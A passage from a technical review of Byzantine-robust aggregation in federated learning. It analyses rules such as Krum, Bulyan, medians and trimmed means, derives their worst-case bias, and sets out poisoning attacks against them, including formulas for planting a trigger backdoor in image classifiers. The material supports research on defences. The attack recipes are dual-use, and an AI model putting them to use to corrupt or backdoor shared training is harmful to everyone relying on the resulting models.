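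El Mhamdi and colleagues give a slightly different argument, that every surviving value lies between two honest ones, but this can fail. Suppose f = 1 and the selected values are −1, 0, 0.1, 5 and 6, where −1 is false. The median is 0.1, and the server keeps −1, 0 and 0.1, so the false value survives despite being below all the honest ones. It is still much nearer to the median than the honest 5 and 6, and the bound holds up to a constant.

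The last step of the proof is weaker. It divides the typical distance between two honest gradients, which is of order σ, by √d. This is valid only if the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, in which case σ/√d equals s. Otherwise each coordinate has its own limit, set by its own noise. In the earlier example where 100 directions hold half the variance, suppose those directions are 100 of the model's parameters. The honest values of each of these parameters have a standard deviation of about 0.07, seventy times σ/√d, so no output can be within σ/√d of all the honest values.

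The 2018 paper's improvement reduces the attacker's margin in one coordinate by a factor of √d, from s√d to s, where s is the per-coordinate noise. In the million-parameter example, the margin falls from 1 to 0.001. The abstract describes the reduction as from at least order √d to order 1/√d. These figures differ by a factor of d because the first is a multiple of s and the second is a multiple of the total noise σ.

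### The room that remains

The attacker can still use that smaller margin in every coordinate at once. A million shifts of 0.001 add up to a vector of length

√(d · (σ/√d)²) = σ,

which is 1 in the example, the same length that the plain distance test allowed. Bulyan stops the attacker from concentrating the shift but does not shorten it.

*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus and Milentijević, 2026) compares aggregation rules by the region in which the output must lie. For the medoid and minimum-diameter averaging, it proves guarantees based on the smallest ball that encloses the honest vectors. A ball extends equally far in every direction, so it leaves room for the single-coordinate attack. A box removes that room by limiting each coordinate separately, but its opposite corners can be far apart. As Damaskinos and colleagues point out, a cube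 with sides of length 1 in d dimensions has a diagonal of √d.

The attacker can get close enough to a corner to reverse the model's update. In the running example, let the 20 Byzantine workers all send the honest average plus a shift of half a standard deviation in every coordinate. The shift has length 0.5, so Krum ranks these vectors above honest ones and selects all 20, along with 40 honest vectors. In a typical coordinate, about 28 of the 40 honest values lie below the false value and 12 above, so the median of all 60 is the false value. The server averages only the 20 values nearest the median, which are the 20 false copies. If the true gradient g is spread evenly over the coordinates, the attacker can choose the shift to be −5g, and the model takes a step of roughly −4g. The plain average of the same 100 vectors would be about g − g = 0, so the model would barely move.

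Bulyan's first stage helps the attacker. It discards 2f vectors, and if all of them are honest, the Byzantine share rises from a fifth of the workers to a third of the selection. Baruch and colleagues exploited this in the spread-out attack that defeated Bulyan in 2019. Other rules that treat coordinates separately face the same difficulty. Choudhary and colleagues explain that an attacker can always move a single coordinate by order √ε times its standard deviation, so such a rule can hardly guarantee a total bias below order √(εd).

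Bulyan's convergence theorem doesn't rule out the reversed step either, because it inherits Krum's condition that the true gradient be longer than η·σ. For 39 workers, 9 of them Byzantine, η is about 18. El-Mhamdi and colleagues replied to Baruch and colleagues that the condition fails only near convergence, when practitioners would stop training anyway and keep the best earlier model. The reply is not convincing, because the training procedure of Baruch and colleagues already returned the model from the round with the best test accuracy, and a condition this strict can also fail long before convergence.

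### Multi-Bulyan

Bulyan discards a lot of honest work. With 39 workers and f = 9, it averages only three values per coordinate. Multi-Bulyan, introduced by El-Mhamdi and colleagues in 2019, was designed to recover some of the loss. In each of its n − 2f − 2 iterations, it records both the vector that Krum selects and the MultiKrum average of the lowest-scoring vectors. In each coordinate, it then takes the median of the selected vectors and averages the n − 4f − 2 recorded averages nearest to that median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that, without an attack, it learns at (n − 2f − 2)/n of the speed of plain averaging, or 58% in the running example.

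Multi-Bulyan still needs on the order of n²d operations for n workers and d parameters, but the distance calculations run well in parallel on a graphics card. Two experiments compared it with the standard PyTorch median, without any attack. With ten million parameters, Multi-Bulyan was faster for up to 15 workers. With 11 workers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it came close to the accuracy of plain averaging, while the median did noticeably worse.

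The case for Multi-Bulyan's robustness therefore rests on its proofs, which have gaps. The proof for MultiKrum assumes that the worst vector it selects scores no higher than any honest vector, but this is guaranteed only for the best one. The gap may be repairable, since the worst selected vector still scores no higher than at least three honest vectors. Bareilles and colleagues, including El Mhamdi, wrote in 2026 that no proof of MultiKrum's robustness had existed, and gave one for a different criterion, the robustness coefficient. For Multi-Bulyan itself, the 2019 paper carries over Bulyan's bound on each coordinate. It does not account for the false vectors that the averages entering the second stage may contain. In an average of 78 vectors, for example, 20 copies of B move the attacked coordinate by about a quarter of c.

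El-Mhamdi and colleagues call Multi-Bulyan "strongly" Byzantine-resilient, meaning that training converges and every coordinate stays within O(1/√d) of some honest gradient. Choudhary and colleagues use "strong" for rules whose total bias does not grow with the dimension. A rule that allows a total shift of order s√d is weak in their sense, even if it fully meets El-Mhamdi and colleagues' 2019 definition.

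## How do small shifts in every coordinate add up?

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* moves every coordinate a little, which gets it past both a distance test and a check on each coordinate. Baruch and colleagues designed it after noticing that earlier attacks and defences all assumed an attacker must change at least one parameter a lot.

### Choosing the size of the shift

For each coordinate k, the attacker computes the mean μ_k and the standard deviation s_k of the honest vectors that its own workers would have sent. All f Byzantine workers then send

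B_k = μ_k + z·s_k,

with the same z everywhere. The attacker wants z to be large, but some honest values must still lie beyond the false one. If the false values and the honest values beyond them make up a majority, the median is the false value itself. The attacker therefore needs

h = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest values further out than its own. It takes the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − h)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

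In Baruch and colleagues' example, the attacker controls 24 of 50 workers, so it needs h = 26 − 24 = 2 honest values beyond its own. This gives (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, which corresponds to z = 1.75 in a table of the normal distribution.

This is a little optimistic, because the formula spreads the two values over all 50 workers when only the 26 honest ones vary. With normal noise, at least two of the 26 honest values exceed 1.75 standard deviations in only about 28% of coordinates. The mistake weakens the attack only slightly, because in the other coordinates the median still shifts a lot, landing on or near the largest honest values. In the experiments, z also never exceeded 1.5.

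With 20 Byzantine workers out of 100, the attacker needs 31 honest values beyond its own, and z is about 0.5. This shift reversed the model's update under Bulyan in the running example.

### One vector against three rules

The attacker does not need to know which rule the server uses. The trimmed mean that Baruch and colleagues attack averages the n − 2f values nearest the median. With n = 50 workers, of which f = 24 are Byzantine, it averages two values. If the median is the false value, both are copies of it.

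For z below 1, the false vector would score well under Krum even if only one attacker sent it. At z = 1.75, its squared distance to an honest vector is about 4σ², twice that between two honest vectors. But 23 of its 24 nearest neighbours are identical copies, so its score is only about 4σ², compared with about 48σ² for an honest vector.

Bulyan's first stage again helps the attacker. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, it selects 27 vectors, which can include all 12 false ones. The false value is then the median in any coordinate where two of the 15 selected honest values lie beyond it.

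The published attack shifts every coordinate upwards in every round, whatever the gradient is. These shifts do harm by accumulating across rounds rather than by opposing training directly.

### What the attack did to trained models

Baruch and colleagues used the same two networks as the Bulyan experiments and divided the data among 51 workers. They first had every worker add half a standard deviation to every parameter, while the server took a plain average. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the harder task, on which honest workers disagree more, so larger shifts can go unnoticed.

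They then corrupted 20% of the workers on CIFAR-10 and set z = 1.

| Rule | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The losses must be relative, because accuracy cannot fall by 66 points from 59.6%, so the paper's headline 50% loss means a fall from about 60% accuracy to about 30%. In the final version, Baruch and colleagues report that the attack causes a 50% loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with fewer than a quarter of the workers.

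Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation, whereas Krum can use the false vector undiluted. Krum lost 33% of its accuracy with only 5% of workers corrupt. But a server can hardly go back to averaging, because the attacker could have one worker send an enormous vector while the others carry out the subtle attack.

On MNIST, Krum selected the false vector at z = 1.5 with 12 of 51 workers corrupt, although 12 copies could be selected only up to about z = 1.36 if the noise were equal and independent in every coordinate. Perhaps some honest vectors were much noisier than others. That would favor the false vector, because its score counts only the 26 closest of the 39 honest vectors and so leaves out the noisiest, while an honest vector's score includes nearly all the other honest vectors.

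### Backdoors within the honest spread

The attacker can also use this room to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to inputs of its choice. In the version by Baruch and colleagues, the attacker trains the model on the backdoor examples with the loss

α·L_backdoor + (1 − α)·Σ_k ((θ′_k − θ_k) / (z·s_k))²,

where θ is the average of its workers' honest parameters and θ′ is the version it will send. The second term measures each change in standard deviations, so parameters on which honest workers disagree can move further. Finally, the attacker clips every parameter to within z standard deviations of the mean.

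A value of z = 0.2 was enough. In the running example, this would allow a shift of length 0.2, twice the length of the true gradient, and the attacker can choose the shift's size and sign separately in each of a million coordinates.

In one test, 12 of the 51 workers were corrupt and tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model assign class 0 to any image with a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in the corner. On MNIST, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of marked images under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, and ordinary accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, it worked on 81% of marked images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but ordinary accuracy fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%. Baruch and colleagues argue that a server training a model for a new task would not know what accuracy to expect.

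Under plain averaging, the backdoor succeeded 37% of the time on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging too, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.6%.

### Pointing the update uphill

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, aimed the shift directly against the gradient. Every Byzantine worker sends

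B = −ε·ḡ,

the honest average reversed and multiplied by a positive number ε. The attack, inner-product manipulation, succeeds if ⟨E[F], g⟩ < 0, because the expected step then goes uphill. A limit on the distance between the rule's output and the true gradient does not prevent this if the limit is larger than the gradient itself.

A single coordinate is enough to show how the median fails. Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, an honest value with the wrong sign. Such values exist whenever the noise is large compared with the gradient. When honest workers outnumber Byzantine ones by exactly one, Xie and colleagues prove that the attacker can turn the update uphill if, in every coordinate,

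s / |g_k| > √(n − f − 1),

where s is the noise and g_k the true gradient in that coordinate. In the running example, with the gradient spread evenly, g_k is 0.0001 and s is 0.001, so the ratio is 10. With 101 workers, 50 of them Byzantine, the threshold is about 7.1 and the attack works. The theorem covers any noise distribution and is very cautious for normal noise, where the smallest of 51 honest values lies about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean and a ratio of 0.44 would do.

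The theorem does not cover the running example, where 20 of the 100 workers are Byzantine, but the median can be calculated directly. If all 20 false values lie on one side, the median shifts toward them until 50 of the 80 honest values are on its other side, which puts it 0.32 standard deviations from the mean. The attacker reverses the update if the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean exceeds about 3.1. At a ratio of 10, the server's update is roughly −2.2g.

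For Krum the reversed vector must be short. The vector −εg lies (1 + ε)·‖g‖ from the true gradient, so it passes the distance test, even without copies, if

σ / ‖g‖ ≥ 1 + ε.

The ratio is again 10 in the running example, which gives the earlier limit of −9g. With a small ε, a ratio just above 1 is enough, although the loss then rises only slowly. Enough identical copies can make the attack work even when honest gradients differ from their average by less than the average's length. For n = 2f + 3, Xie and colleagues prove this under a minimum spacing between honest gradients, if there are more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest workers. This threshold is 20 for ε = 1 and 884 for ε = 0.1.

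They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which 12 were Byzantine for the median and 11 for Krum, close to the largest share each rule allows. The median failed at both positive values of ε they tried, 0.1 and 10. When the Byzantine workers sent only zeros, training stalled. Krum failed for small ε and at ε = 1, but rejected the false vectors at ε = 10. This explains why Krum had survived a similar test in 2017, when Blanchard and colleagues had the attacker send the reversed gradient, greatly scaled up.

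Xie and colleagues propose redefining Byzantine tolerance as a non-negative inner product. The 2017 definition already required a stricter version of this, but Krum's theorem guarantees it only when the gradient is much longer than the noise. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) describes this kind of condition as the only known way to check in theory whether a rule has the 2017 property. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* reports that no rule can satisfy the condition if workers add privacy noise of a fixed size to their gradients.

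A conference reviewer raised a related objection to the paper by Baruch and colleagues, asking whether it is a tautology that defences fail outside their assumptions. The objection is logically fair, but the condition is sufficient for a defence to work, not necessary, so experiments were needed to show that violating it often does lead to failure. In their final abstract, Baruch and colleagues state that the attack works only when the variance between workers is high enough. Workers can reduce that variance with momentum, which averages their gradients over several rounds, and Farhadkhani and colleagues cite experiments in which this helped some rules against both attacks.

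### Fitting the attack to the rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can do better than a fixed formula. Fang and colleagues treat each round as an optimisation problem. They record whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, then look for the false vectors that push the rule's output furthest in the opposite direction.

Against Krum, the attacker moves every parameter of the current model by the same amount λ in the wrong direction. The attacker starts from a proven upper limit on λ and halves it until Krum would select the modified model. The other Byzantine workers send near-copies of that model to support it.

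Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker sends values just beyond the most extreme honest value, on the side toward which it wants to shift the result. The trimmed mean discards all the false values, but it also discards the f honest values at the opposite end, so the average of the remaining values shifts toward the attacker's side. The table gives the resulting shift in the running example, where the true gradient has length 0.1.

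| Rule | False values half a standard deviation out | False values at the edge of the honest range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20 from each end | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Krum | 0.50 | rejects them |

Fang and colleagues also used 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, but gave each worker somewhat different data. When the attacker knew all the honest updates, the attack raised a neural network's error rate on MNIST from 11% to 77% under Krum, from 6% to 23% under the trimmed mean and from 6% to 32% under the median. When the attacker saw only its own workers' updates, the error rates were 75%, 14% and 28%. In that case the attacker had to guess which way each parameter would move, and it guessed right for 76% of them in the trimmed-mean test. Random false vectors with the same spread as the honest ones had almost no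 effect.

Based on the geometry, the attack should harm the trimmed mean more than the median. It did with logistic regression on MNIST, where the error rates under full knowledge were 52% for the trimmed mean and 29% for the median, but the median did worse with the neural network. The final error evidently depends on more than the size of the bias in one round. The server might not detect the attack, because the training error kept falling until convergence.

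Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, use a simpler search. The attacker sends

B = ḡ + γ·p,

fixes the direction p and adjusts γ up and down to find the largest value that still works. For p they try the reversed average, the reversed signs of the average, and the reversed standard deviations. If the attacker knows the rule, it checks candidates against that rule. For MultiKrum, for example, it wants the largest γ at which the server still selects every false vector.

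An attacker that does not know the aggregation rule uses one of two distance limits. In the Min-Max attack, the false vector can be no further from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest vectors can be no larger than the largest such sum for any honest vector. When the honest vectors are equally noisy, both limits allow a shift of almost exactly σ, the same as the simple distance test. The two limits differ when some honest vectors are outliers, because a single distant pair is enough to loosen the Min-Max limit.

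The next table shows results for CIFAR-10 with an AlexNet-type network. The attacker controlled 10 of 50 workers and knew all the honest gradients. The last five columns give the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Fitted to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
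| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 12.3 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

The fitted attack reduced accuracy under Krum to about 10%, equivalent to random guessing among ten classes. Min-Sum came within a few points of the fitted attack against Bulyan and the median, so hiding its aggregation rule would have protected the server very little. The comparison somewhat understates the strength of Fang and colleagues' attack, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr acknowledge works better when workers hold different data.

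The direction of the shift mattered as much as its size. Against MultiKrum on CIFAR-10, reversed standard deviations lowered the model's performance by 37 points, while the reversed average lowered it by only 14. Against Krum on MNIST, reversed signs lowered performance by 24 points, but the reversed average improved it by about 5. An attacker can find the best direction by testing candidates on a small simulated system, because the ranking of directions carried over to the full system.

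These attacks were far less damaging in some settings. On MNIST, none of the attacks in the comparison lowered the median's accuracy by more than 4.4 points. On a dataset of shopping records, *A Little Is Enough* raised Krum's accuracy by 16 points. When the server drew only 10 of the 50 workers each round, the fitted attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 14.0 points instead of 45.8, because many rounds included few or no Byzantine workers. Choudhary and colleagues later fitted an attack, HiDRA, to practical versions of spectral filtering.

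### Hiding among skewed honest gradients

The attacks described so far place the false vectors around the honest average, but there may be a better place when workers hold different data. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots honest gradients from such training and shows that many form a dense group away from the overall average. The paper's attack, STRIKE, hides the false vectors in that group.

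The attacker needs to know all the honest gradients. It draws a line from their average towards their coordinate-wise median and picks the n − 2f gradients that lie furthest along it. It then places its f vectors as far from the overall average as possible while keeping each within the group's diameter. The group and the false vectors together number n − f, the assumed number of honest gradients, so the f honest gradients left out look like the Byzantine ones. The same error occurred in the five-vector example, when MultiKrum kept the false (0, 0) and threw out the honest (5, 4).

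A small robustness coefficient κ does not protect against this, because its definition covers every subset of n − f vectors, whether or not they are all honest. The squared distance from the rule's output to each subset's average can be at most κ times that subset's variance. So the more tightly clustered a subset is, the closer the output must stay to its average, even if a quarter of its members are false.

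Liu and colleagues compared STRIKE with six earlier attacks against seven aggregation rules. One was DnC, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, which removes the vectors furthest along the direction of greatest variance. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, STRIKE reduced accuracy under DnC to 18%, while the best earlier attack reduced it to 75%. The figures were 22% and 62% under MultiKrum, and 39% and 66% under the geometric median. On CIFAR-10, STRIKE's lead was much smaller, at 59% against 61% for DnC and 48% against 49% for the median, which is within the variation between runs.

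Two remedies for differing data helped only partly. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each vector with the average of those closest to it before the server applies a rule. On a 12-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, STRIKE still reduced accuracy to about 40% despite this step, while the best of three earlier attacks reduced it to between 54% and 59%. The other remedy, bucketing, averages vectors in small random groups. Under bucketing, Min-Sum did about as well as STRIKE against three of the seven rules.

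STRIKE's advantage shrank as the workers' data became more alike, as expected if it relies on skewed gradients. But its success alone would not prove that the gradients are skewed, because the vectors furthest along a line form an off-centre group even when the whole set is symmetric.

### Attacking without coordination

All these attacks assume that the Byzantine workers share information. *XFED* questions whether they could do so in a large system. To control 20% of a million phones, an attacker would have to infect 200,000 devices and keep them in contact without a firewall detecting them. The attacker could instead register fake clients. *PoisonedFL* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) uses the same basic idea as a fixed shift, but keeps the false updates consistent across rounds as well as within each round.

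The XFED attack needs neither fake clients nor messages between devices. Each infected device trains honestly to obtain a parameter vector φ and sends

φ − μ·φ/‖φ‖.

The device chooses μ based on how much the global model has changed from round to round. It takes the median change in each parameter, adds four times the typical deviation from that median, and uses the length of the resulting vector as μ. It needs no other information about honest updates or the server's rule.

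The false vectors are still very similar because φ consists mostly of the global model, which every device has just received. They all pull the parameters towards zero. If the devices reversed only their own noisy gradients, the vectors would be much less similar, and their errors would mostly cancel.

The tests covered six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious. Against the older rules, XFED was roughly as strong as attacks that require collusion. On MNIST, it did 12 points of damage to the median, 15 to the trimmed mean and 13 to MultiKrum, compared with 14, 21 and 12 for the attack of Fang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with the median, PoisonedFL did the most damage, 38 points compared with 26 for XFED.

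The attacks differed most against newer defences. On MNIST, XFED lowered accuracy by 79 to 81 points against each of clipped clustering, SignGuard, FreqFed and FLAME, which left the models close to random guessing. None of the earlier attacks had lowered accuracy by more than about 35 points against any of these four. Only FLTrust kept the drop from XFED below 9 points on every dataset. In FLTrust, the server compares each update with one it computes from its own small set of trusted data.

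## How far can an attacker move each estimator?

A successful attack shows that an attacker can bias a rule's output by at least that much, but a better attack may exist. An upper bound is a proof that no attack can cause more than a certain bias. A lower bound gives an example in which the bias reaches a certain size, either for one rule or for every rule the server could use. If a rule's upper and lower bounds are equal, they give its exact worst-case bias.

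### The limit in one dimension

Suppose 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, each send a value for a single parameter, and the server receives 80 zeros and 20 ones. The honest workers may all have sent 0, in which case the honest average is 0. Or the Byzantine workers may have sent 20 of the zeros, and the honest workers the other 60 zeros and all 20 ones. The honest average is then 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, and if it outputs 0 when the second is true, its error is 0.58 standard deviations.

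More generally, a fraction ε of the honest values can lie about 1/√ε standard deviations from the rest. Such a group shifts the mean by about ε · 1/√ε = √ε standard deviations, and the server cannot distinguish it from a Byzantine group of the same size. This explains the √ε limit that Diakonikolas and Kane give for bounded variance.

Gaussian noise leaves the attacker less room because it rarely produces such distant values. The attacker has to rely on the overlap between two normal distributions with slightly different means, adding false values that make the two cases look the same. With 20% Byzantine workers, this works for means up to 0.64 standard deviations apart, so any output can be wrong by at least half that distance, or 0.32, however many workers there are. The median's worst error is also 0.32, so no rule for a single parameter has a better guarantee than the median when the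 noise is Gaussian and there are many workers.

The table shows how the limit, up to constant factors, depends on what is known about the noise. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives the limit for noise with a bounded fourth moment, and Diakonikolas and Kane give the others.

| Known about the noise | Unavoidable error, in standard deviations | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.01 |
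|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ε | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Tails no heavier than Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| Bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.30 | 0.032 |
| Bounded variance | √ε | 0.45 | 0.100 |

A server that knows nothing about the noise cannot guarantee any bound on its error. Diakonikolas and Kane illustrate this with distributions in which the mean has probability ε and no other value repeats. Without an attacker, the server can find the mean by waiting for a repeated value. An attacker who replaces every sample equal to the mean removes all information about it.

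None of these limits grows with the number of parameters. Lai and colleagues point out that the best possible error is the same in any dimension when measured against the noise in the noisiest direction. The next section covers efficient algorithms that come close to this error.

### Adding up the coordinates

A rule that treats each parameter separately can have the one-dimensional error in all d parameters at once, which makes the total error √d times as large. In units of the per-coordinate noise s, the total error is therefore of order ε√d for Gaussian noise and √(εd) for noise with bounded variance.

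In the running example, the median shifts by 0.32 standard deviations in each coordinate, for a total distance of 0.32, about three times the length of the true gradient. With enough workers, the unavoidable error would be of order 0.0003. A hundred workers are far too few to reach that level, because even the average of the 80 honest gradients is about 0.11 from the true gradient by chance.

Choudhary and colleagues list √(εd) as the worst-case bias of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. This is right for the trimmed mean but not for the median. Under Gaussian noise, the median's error is smaller, of order ε√d. If the noise is only known to have bounded variance, the error can be larger than √(εd). In an example from Allouah and colleagues, half the honest workers send −1 and half send 1. A single Byzantine worker can then move the median to 1, one standard deviation from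 the honest workers' average, even if there are thousands of them. If this happens in every coordinate, the bias is s√d however small ε is.

Skewed data can separate a median from the average even without an attacker. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) includes a known result that both the coordinate-wise and the geometric median lie within σ, the total noise, of the average of the same vectors. Averaging over a large batch makes sampling noise more symmetric, so the Gaussian figure is probably the better guide when all workers draw on the same data.

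### The geometric median

The geometric median handles whole vectors, but its bias also grows like √d. At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing towards all the inputs sum to zero. Suppose all f false vectors lie in the same direction from the honest average, and the output has moved a distance t towards them. Each false vector pulls the output forward with strength 1. The honest gradients lie about σ away, almost at right angles to this direction, so each pulls back with a strength of only t/√(σ² + t²). The forces balance when

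(n − f) · t/√(σ² + t²) = f, which gives t = σ · f/√(n(n − 2f)).

For small ε, t is about εσ, or εs√d. With 20 Byzantine workers out of 100, t is 0.26σ, so in the running example the output moves by 0.26, more than twice the length of the true gradient.

The false vectors need not be outliers. Only their direction matters, so a shift of 0.3, which would pass a distance check, works as well as a shift of 300. Lai and colleagues proved that the geometric median's error can grow with √d, and *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* states the bound as order ε√d for Gaussian data. Diakonikolas and Kane note that even unlimited samples do not help.

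### The robustness coefficient

The figures for Gaussian noise do not cover every set of honest gradients. The robustness coefficient does. Bareilles and colleagues define it as the largest possible value of

κ* = ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / Σ_S,

over all vectors x₁, …, xₙ and all sets S of n − f workers. Here x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S and Σ_S is their total variance. The definition covers every such set because the server does not know which workers are honest. Allouah and colleagues, who introduced the criterion in 2023, call a rule (f, κ)-robust if κ is at least this large, so their κ is an upper bound on κ*.

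No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). The proof uses the 80 zeros and 20 ones. If the zeros are the honest values, their variance is zero, so a rule with a finite coefficient must output exactly 0. If 20 of the zeros are false instead, that output has a squared error of 1/16 and the honest values have a variance of 3/16. The ratio is 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f) here. Given an upper limit on the variance, a server could answer 0.125 and halve the worst error. But a finite coefficient doesn't allow this, because it requires zero error when all the honest workers agree.

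#### Trimmed mean and median

For the trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues prove an upper bound of 6·f/(n − 2f)·(1 + f/(n − 2f)), or 2.67 in the running example. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact values for the trimmed mean and the two medians open. The trimmed mean's value follows from an earlier proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues, which shows that in each coordinate the trimmed mean lies between the average of the n − 2f smallest honest values and the average of the n − 2f largest. The average of any 60 out of 80 numbers differs from the average of all 80 by at most √(20/60) standard deviations. Squaring this gives a coefficient of f/(n − 2f), which is exact because no rule can have a smaller one.

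The same reasoning applies to the coordinate-wise median. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, the median lies between the average of the 31 smallest honest values and the average of the 31 largest, which gives a coefficient of at most 49/31, or 1.58. The median reaches this limit when 49 honest workers send 1 and the other 31 send 0, along with all the Byzantine workers. The median is then 0, because 51 of the 100 values are 0, although the honest average is 0.61. Allouah and colleagues' bound for the median, 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))², is 7.11 here, more than four times the coefficient the median can actually reach.

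Their bound for the geometric median is the same and comes from the triangle inequality. By definition, the geometric median z has a total distance to all the vectors no greater than the honest average has. If z is far from the honest average, it is also far from the n − f honest vectors. At most f false vectors can offset this by being closer. The result is

‖z − x̄_S‖ ≤ 2/(n − 2f) · (sum of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖ over S),

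which is at most 2.67σ in the running example. The exact worst case is unknown, but the coefficient is at least 1.58, because the geometric median also outputs 0 in the example with 51 zeros.

#### Krum and MultiKrum

For these bounds, Krum sums over n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than in the original, which lets it tolerate any f < n/2. The selected vector's score is at most the average honest score, and the honest variance limits that average. At least n − 2f of the selected vector's neighbours belong to S, so a low score keeps the vector close to S. Allouah and colleagues used this argument to obtain an upper bound of 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). Bareilles and colleagues reduced the factor 6 to (√2 + 1)², about 5.83, which lowers the bound from 8 to 7.77 in the running example.

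Their lower bound for Krum is (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) when n is even, and again comes from the example with 51 zeros. In high dimension, the identical copies described earlier can move Krum slightly further. If all honest vectors are equally far apart, Krum can select a false vector whose squared distance from the honest average is almost n/(n − 2f) times the total variance. In the running example, n/(n − 2f) is 1.67, while the lower bound is 1.58.

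For MultiKrum with m = n − f, Bareilles and colleagues prove that

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )²,

and, if n > 3f, that κ* ≥ 4f/(n − 2f). The lower bound has an instructive example. Sixty honest workers send 0, the other 20 honest workers send −1, and the Byzantine workers send a value just below 1. The false values are very slightly closer to the zeros than the honest −1s are, so MultiKrum keeps them and drops the −1s. The output is 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. The attacker gains once from adding its own vectors and again from displacing honest ones.

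Averaging only a few vectors does not improve the proved bound. In the running example, the bound falls below Krum's only when m, the number of vectors averaged, reaches about 50. If the Byzantine fraction is very small, the threshold is about 17% of n.

The next table shows the results for 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine. The last column gives the bias for equal Gaussian noise in high dimension, ignoring sampling noise. Since σ is 1 in the running example, these values are also how far the output moves.

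| Rule | κ* at least | κ* at most | Worst-case bias, in σ | Bias with Gaussian noise, in σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 0.32 |
| Geometric median | 1.58 | 7.11 | 1.26 to 2.67 | 0.26 |
| Krum | 1.67 | 7.77 | 1.29 to 2.79 | 1.28 |
| MultiKrum, m = 80 | 1.33 | 4.43 | 1.15 to 2.11 | 0.32 |

In the worst case, an attacker can move the trimmed mean less than the other estimators, but with Gaussian noise the attacker can move it further than either median. The two columns differ because the worst case also assumes the most unfavourable honest gradients, which the attacker does not choose. Krum's two values are nearly equal because ordinary high-dimensional noise is already close to Krum's worst known case.

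### Why the coefficient looks free of dimension

The number of parameters appears nowhere in these formulas. Allouah and colleagues present this as an improvement over earlier analyses, and it is one, but the bias can still grow with d. Their proof for coordinate-wise rules shows why. Suppose the squared error in each coordinate is at most κ times the honest variance in that coordinate. Adding up all the coordinates gives

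squared bias ≤ κ · (total variance).

Both sides are sums over d coordinates, so d cancels in the ratio. But when the noise is equal across coordinates, the total variance is still ds², and the bias can reach √κ·s√d. For a trimmed mean with small ε, κ* is about ε, so the bias can again grow as √(εd).

The ratio of the bias to the standard deviation of the noise in the noisiest direction is √(κr), where r is the effective dimension. For the trimmed mean in the running example, this is √(1,000,000/3), or about 577. In the earlier example with unequal noise and an effective dimension of 200, it is about 8.

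When the noise is spread over many directions, other rules can do much better than one with the smallest possible κ*, if they have enough data to use the difference between the total variance and the largest directional variance. The proof of the universal lower bound does not show that a large bias is unavoidable in this case, because it uses zeros and ones that lie on a single line, where the two variances are equal.

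### Why a small number of workers limits the damage

Farhadkhani and colleagues used a different measure in 2022. A rule is an (f, λ)-resilient averaging rule if, for every set S of n − f workers,

‖F − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two vectors in S).

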